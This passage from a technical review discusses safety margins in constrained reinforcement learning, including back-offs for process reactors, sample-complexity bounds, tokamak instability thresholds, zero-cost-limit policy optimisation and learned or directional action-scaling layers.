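*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) adds back-offs to Q-learning, which learns the value of each action. A second set of networks predicts the worst violation from the current step onwards, so the policy starts to slow its approach before it reaches the limit. The researchers compared this method with a predictive controller that had no back-offs. In the second case, the temperature of a reactor had to stay below 420 kelvin and its volume below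 800 litres.

| Method | Bioreactor: runs over a limit | Bioreactor: product | Reactor: runs over a limit | Reactor: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with back-offs | 1% | 0.166 | 9% | 532 |
| Q-learning without back-offs | 82% | 0.169 | 44% | 680 |
| Predictive control without back-offs | 53% | 0.168 | 66% | 714 |

Meeting the safety target reduced the bioreactor's product by 2% and the reactor's by 22%, even though the reactor was allowed to break its limits in 10% of runs and the bioreactor in only 1%. The difference would be explained if the reactor's product falls faster as safety increases, since the multiplier is then larger. The comparison overstates the loss, because part of the 680 came from runs that broke the limits, and a plant could not count on that output.

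All of these results come from simulations, and the back-offs are reliable only if the simulated errors are realistic. They include no margin for disturbances that the model leaves out.

### What a guarantee against violations takes in data

When a designer has to learn how the environment behaves, the margin must cover the errors in that knowledge. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how much data this takes. They assume a simulator that can sample the next state for any state and action. The learner must find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ζ is the room that the safest policy leaves under the limit. Apart from logarithmic factors, the learner needs

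SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) samples if the policy may exceed the limit by ε,

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples if it may not exceed the limit at all.

The first figure is the same as for a problem with no constraint. The second is higher because of the margin. To be sure of meeting the true limit d, the learner trains with d − Δ, where Δ is larger than the error in its estimated costs. The bound on lost reward then contains the term

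2Δλ,

which is again the multiplier times a margin. The factor of 2 arises because the estimates can also make the best policy look Δ more costly than it is.

The multiplier can be as large as about 2/((1 − γ)ζ), so to keep the loss below ε, the margin Δ must be proportional to ε(1 − γ)ζ. Halving ζ therefore halves the margin, which quadruples the data needed because the estimation error falls only with the square root of the number of samples. If the safest policy leaves a tenth of the largest possible room, ruling out violations takes about 100 times as many samples as allowing small ones. Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

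Later work found the same dependence on ζ in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) covers learners that must act in the environment and can't sample arbitrary states. For episodes of H steps, it gives SAH³/ε² samples if small violations are allowed and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if none are. The method in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) tightens the limit by εζ/32 and again needs data in proportion to 1/(ε²ζ²). With several constraints, as in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025), ζ is the smallest room that a single policy leaves under any of the limits, so conflicting limits can make a problem hard even if each is easy to meet alone.

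These guarantees apply to the policy at the end of training. Tightening the limit does not stop the learner from breaking it while collecting data. Vaswani and colleagues' guarantee also covers only the mixture of all the policies from training, not any single one.

### Three thresholds in a fusion reactor

An experiment on a real machine shows that a more cautious threshold is not always safer. A tokamak confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Higher pressure gives more fusion power, but it can also set off a tearing instability, which breaks up the magnetic surfaces and can end the run abruptly. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a controller for the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. It adjusted the power of the heating beams and the shape of the plasma. Its reward was

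the plasma pressure, if T < k,

k − T, otherwise,

where T is the predicted likelihood of an instability 25 milliseconds later and k is a threshold. They trained controllers with three thresholds and tried each on the machine.

| Threshold k | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | T stayed below 0.2 until 5 seconds, but a large instability struck at 5.5 seconds |
| 0.5 | The plasma stayed stable until the planned end, and the pressure recovered |
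| 0.7 | The plasma stayed stable until the planned end, but T remained around 0.7 |

The most cautious controller failed because of a second limit, a minimum beam power that the operators had set to keep the plasma in its high-performance state. The controller had never encountered this minimum in training. Its low threshold gave it a large margin against the instability but made it cut the power often, so the power kept reaching the minimum. When the model predicted the instability 300 milliseconds ahead, the controller tried to reduce the power, but it was already at the minimum.

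With k = 0.5, T stayed just below the threshold until the end, so the controller was still boundary-hugging, but the limit already included a margin. It also did better over time than a conventional controller that held a safe, low pressure. Seo and colleagues conclude that the best threshold lies in between. However, they compared only one plasma run per threshold, so the ranking could be due to chance and is less certain than the explanation for the failure at k = 0.2.

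*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes PACMAN, a common software framework for learned predictors and controllers. One of its aims is to handle conflicting commands. Lower-level software may also reject a request for beam power that violates the configured limits, and a controller does not run if an essential measurement is missing. Several experiments used PACMAN, including one with a reinforcement learning controller and one with a separate system that predicts tearing and switches between preset modes in response.

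### When the margin takes up the whole allowance

If a single violation would be catastrophic, the designer may set the cost limit to zero. Many agents then avoid violations by not doing the task. For example, CPO, like C-TRPO, ignores reward while the policy is over the limit. Once the policy's cost reaches zero, CPO accepts only updates that keep it there. Training usually has to pass through some violations to reach a useful policy, so it gets stuck at one that doesn't do the task.

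*SB-TRPO* loosens this rule. Each update must achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, but can otherwise raise the reward. The researchers set this fraction to 0.75, whereas a fraction of 1 gives CPO. They compared the method with eleven others on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each and a cost limit of zero. The table shows the reward and, in brackets, the share of episodes without a violation.

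| Method | PointGoal | PointButton | CarCircle | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 (68%) | 1.9 (47%) | 7.5 (99%) | 860 (100%) |
| CPO | −1.5 (86%) | −3.2 (76%) | 1.0 (99%) | 880 (100%) |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 (88%) | −2.3 (76%) | 0.6 (97%) | 7 (82%) |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 (34%) | 9.9 (15%) | 8.4 (96%) | 970 (100%) |

On the first two tasks, CPO and C-TRPO were safer but earned negative rewards. On PointGoal, a negative reward means the robot tended to move away from its goals. SB-TRPO completed part of the task with fewer violations than FOCOPS. On Hopper, CPO did as well as SB-TRPO, and FOCOPS did slightly better, so a limit of zero does not always stop an agent from learning.

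Raising the fraction from 0.6 to 0.9 on two tasks increased safety but reduced reward, and the trade-off was nearly linear. SB-TRPO still exceeded the limit in more than half of the PointButton episodes, which would rule it out for applications that need a limit of zero, unless a safety filter caught the remaining violations.

### Margins that depend on the action

A margin need not apply equally to every action. Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, train a second network, the regulator, that multiplies each component of a proposed action by a factor ρ between 0 and 1. It learns to minimise

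w·(predicted cost of the scaled action) − κ·log ρ,

where w and κ are weights. The logarithm is a barrier against scaling everything down to nothing. If the predicted cost is q·ρ, the best factor is κ/(wq), or 1 if that is smaller. Doubling the predicted cost then halves the action, so the margin adjusts itself to the risk.

On five running robots with speed limits, the regulator reduced total cost during training by up to 126 times compared with PPO and a PID multiplier. One version of the method achieved that maximum on Walker2d. Other comparisons were less one-sided. On Walker2d, the other version had about twice the cost of a rival method that edits unsafe actions. On Ant, both versions earned less reward than another rival, by 11% and 41%. Each result is an average over only three runs.

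The learned margin also did not fully compensate for noise. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to observations and actions, task return fell from 2,571 to 1,510 and total cost rose from 412 to 849. A margin sized by the zσ rule would have grown with the noise and held the violation rate steady, but the larger margin would have reduced reward more.

Scaling down the policy's actions works only if smaller actions are safer, as with motor torque. A vehicle about to hit a wall needs to brake harder, and the regulator cannot add braking beyond what the policy outputs.

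Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a different safety layer, called ATACOM, which slows any motion that is perpendicular to a nearby boundary. In the example of a vehicle approaching a wall, it multiplies the proposed speed by

A / √(1 + A²), with A = e^(βμ) − 1,

where μ is the gap to the wall and a smaller β means a wider margin. At a gap of 0.1, the factor is 0.54 for β = 5 and 0.10 for β = 1. The original layer applies this factor in both directions. With β = 1, a vehicle that tries to back away from the wall at a speed of 1 moves at only 0.1, so the wide margin traps it in the place it was meant to avoid.

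The directional version first checks whether an action would bring the machine closer to the boundary, and leaves the action unchanged if it would not. With a perfect model, this does not reduce safety, because it exempts only actions that were already safe.

The researchers tested both versions on simulated air hockey and a simulated drone, with 15 seeds each. The directional version learned faster on every task and usually ended with better performance, with violations close to zero for both. It also kept its performance when they widened the margin. But it had slightly more violations early in training, and on the most realistic air hockey robot, its faster movements caused small violations because the model left out the motors' torque. When the layer had to learn the constraints from data, the directional version made no clear difference on one of two tasks.

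### The case against large margins

The simplest objection to a safety margin is that it reduces performance, and the reactor's 22% loss shows that the reduction can be serious. Some of the loss may be accidental, because a planned margin adds to any unintended slack like the slack Fan and colleagues found. In the speed example, a barrier penalty of strength 1 and a planned margin of 0.16 together put the vehicle almost 0.38 below the limit, which is farther than needed for a 0.1% violation rate. A designer should therefore measure how much slack a trained policy already has before adding a margin.

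A common argument for margins is that the first part of a margin prevents most violations. In the speed example, the first 0.16 prevents nine in ten. Better sensors and models also allow the same protection with less loss of reward. Adversarial training had much the same effect as a margin, but on some tasks it reduced reward by over a third.

Agents that never learn the task are harder to fix, because later tuning cannot recover a skill that training did not produce. Petsagkourakis and colleagues add that too large a back-off can leave no feasible policy. One solution is to start training with a loose limit and tighten it. In the bioreactor, Pan and colleagues began training with the nitrate limit at 1,300 milligrams per litre and gradually lowered it to the true limit of 800. This is reasonable in a simulator but not on a real plant, which would exceed the true limit during early training.

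Large margins may also lead operators to disable the protection, because the machine keeps slowing down for no visible reason. Suppose a margin of 0.31 holds violations to 0.1% of steps, but operators disable it 5% of the time and drive at 5. The vehicle is then over the limit on about 5% of steps, as often as with a margin of 0.16 that is never disabled, and its violations are far larger. Experiments with simulated agents cannot measure how often operators would do this, but the risk is a good reason to count interventions as well as violations when choosing a margin, and to prefer methods that interfere only when the machine is heading for the limit.

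### Fixed, uncertainty-scaled and learned margins

A fixed margin is easy to check and explain, but it has to be large enough for the worst conditions. Suppose the vehicle's speed error has a standard deviation of 0.05 on smooth roads, which make up 90% of its route, and 0.2 on rough ones. To keep violations at 5% or less on both, a fixed margin must be 0.33, which reduces the reward by 1.42 everywhere. A margin that scales with the error is 0.08 on smooth roads and 0.33 on rough ones, and reduces the reward by 0.44 on average.

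The saving depends on the vehicle identifying the type of road correctly. If it mistakes a rough road for a smooth one, it keeps a margin of 0.08 and breaks the limit on 34% of steps.

| Type of margin | What sets its size | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The designer's choice | The thresholds of Seo and colleagues | Too large in easy conditions, and it may push the machine into another limit |
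| Uncertainty-scaled | The measured or simulated spread of errors | The back-offs of Petsagkourakis and colleagues | Too small if the model leaves out a source of error |
| Learned | Predicted cost | The regulator of Dawood and colleagues | Too small where the predictions are too low |

The corrections for disagreement between cost critics and between simulators, described earlier, also belong in the second row.

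A learned margin can pick up patterns nobody thought to specify, such as which joint of a robot is the risky one. But it relies on a cost critic, and critics tend to underestimate cost, especially where violations are rare. The margin is therefore likely to be smallest in the situations the agent has seen least. Setting a fixed minimum under a learned or scaled margin guards against this, and the reward it gives up is easy to estimate in advance by multiplying the minimum by the multiplier.
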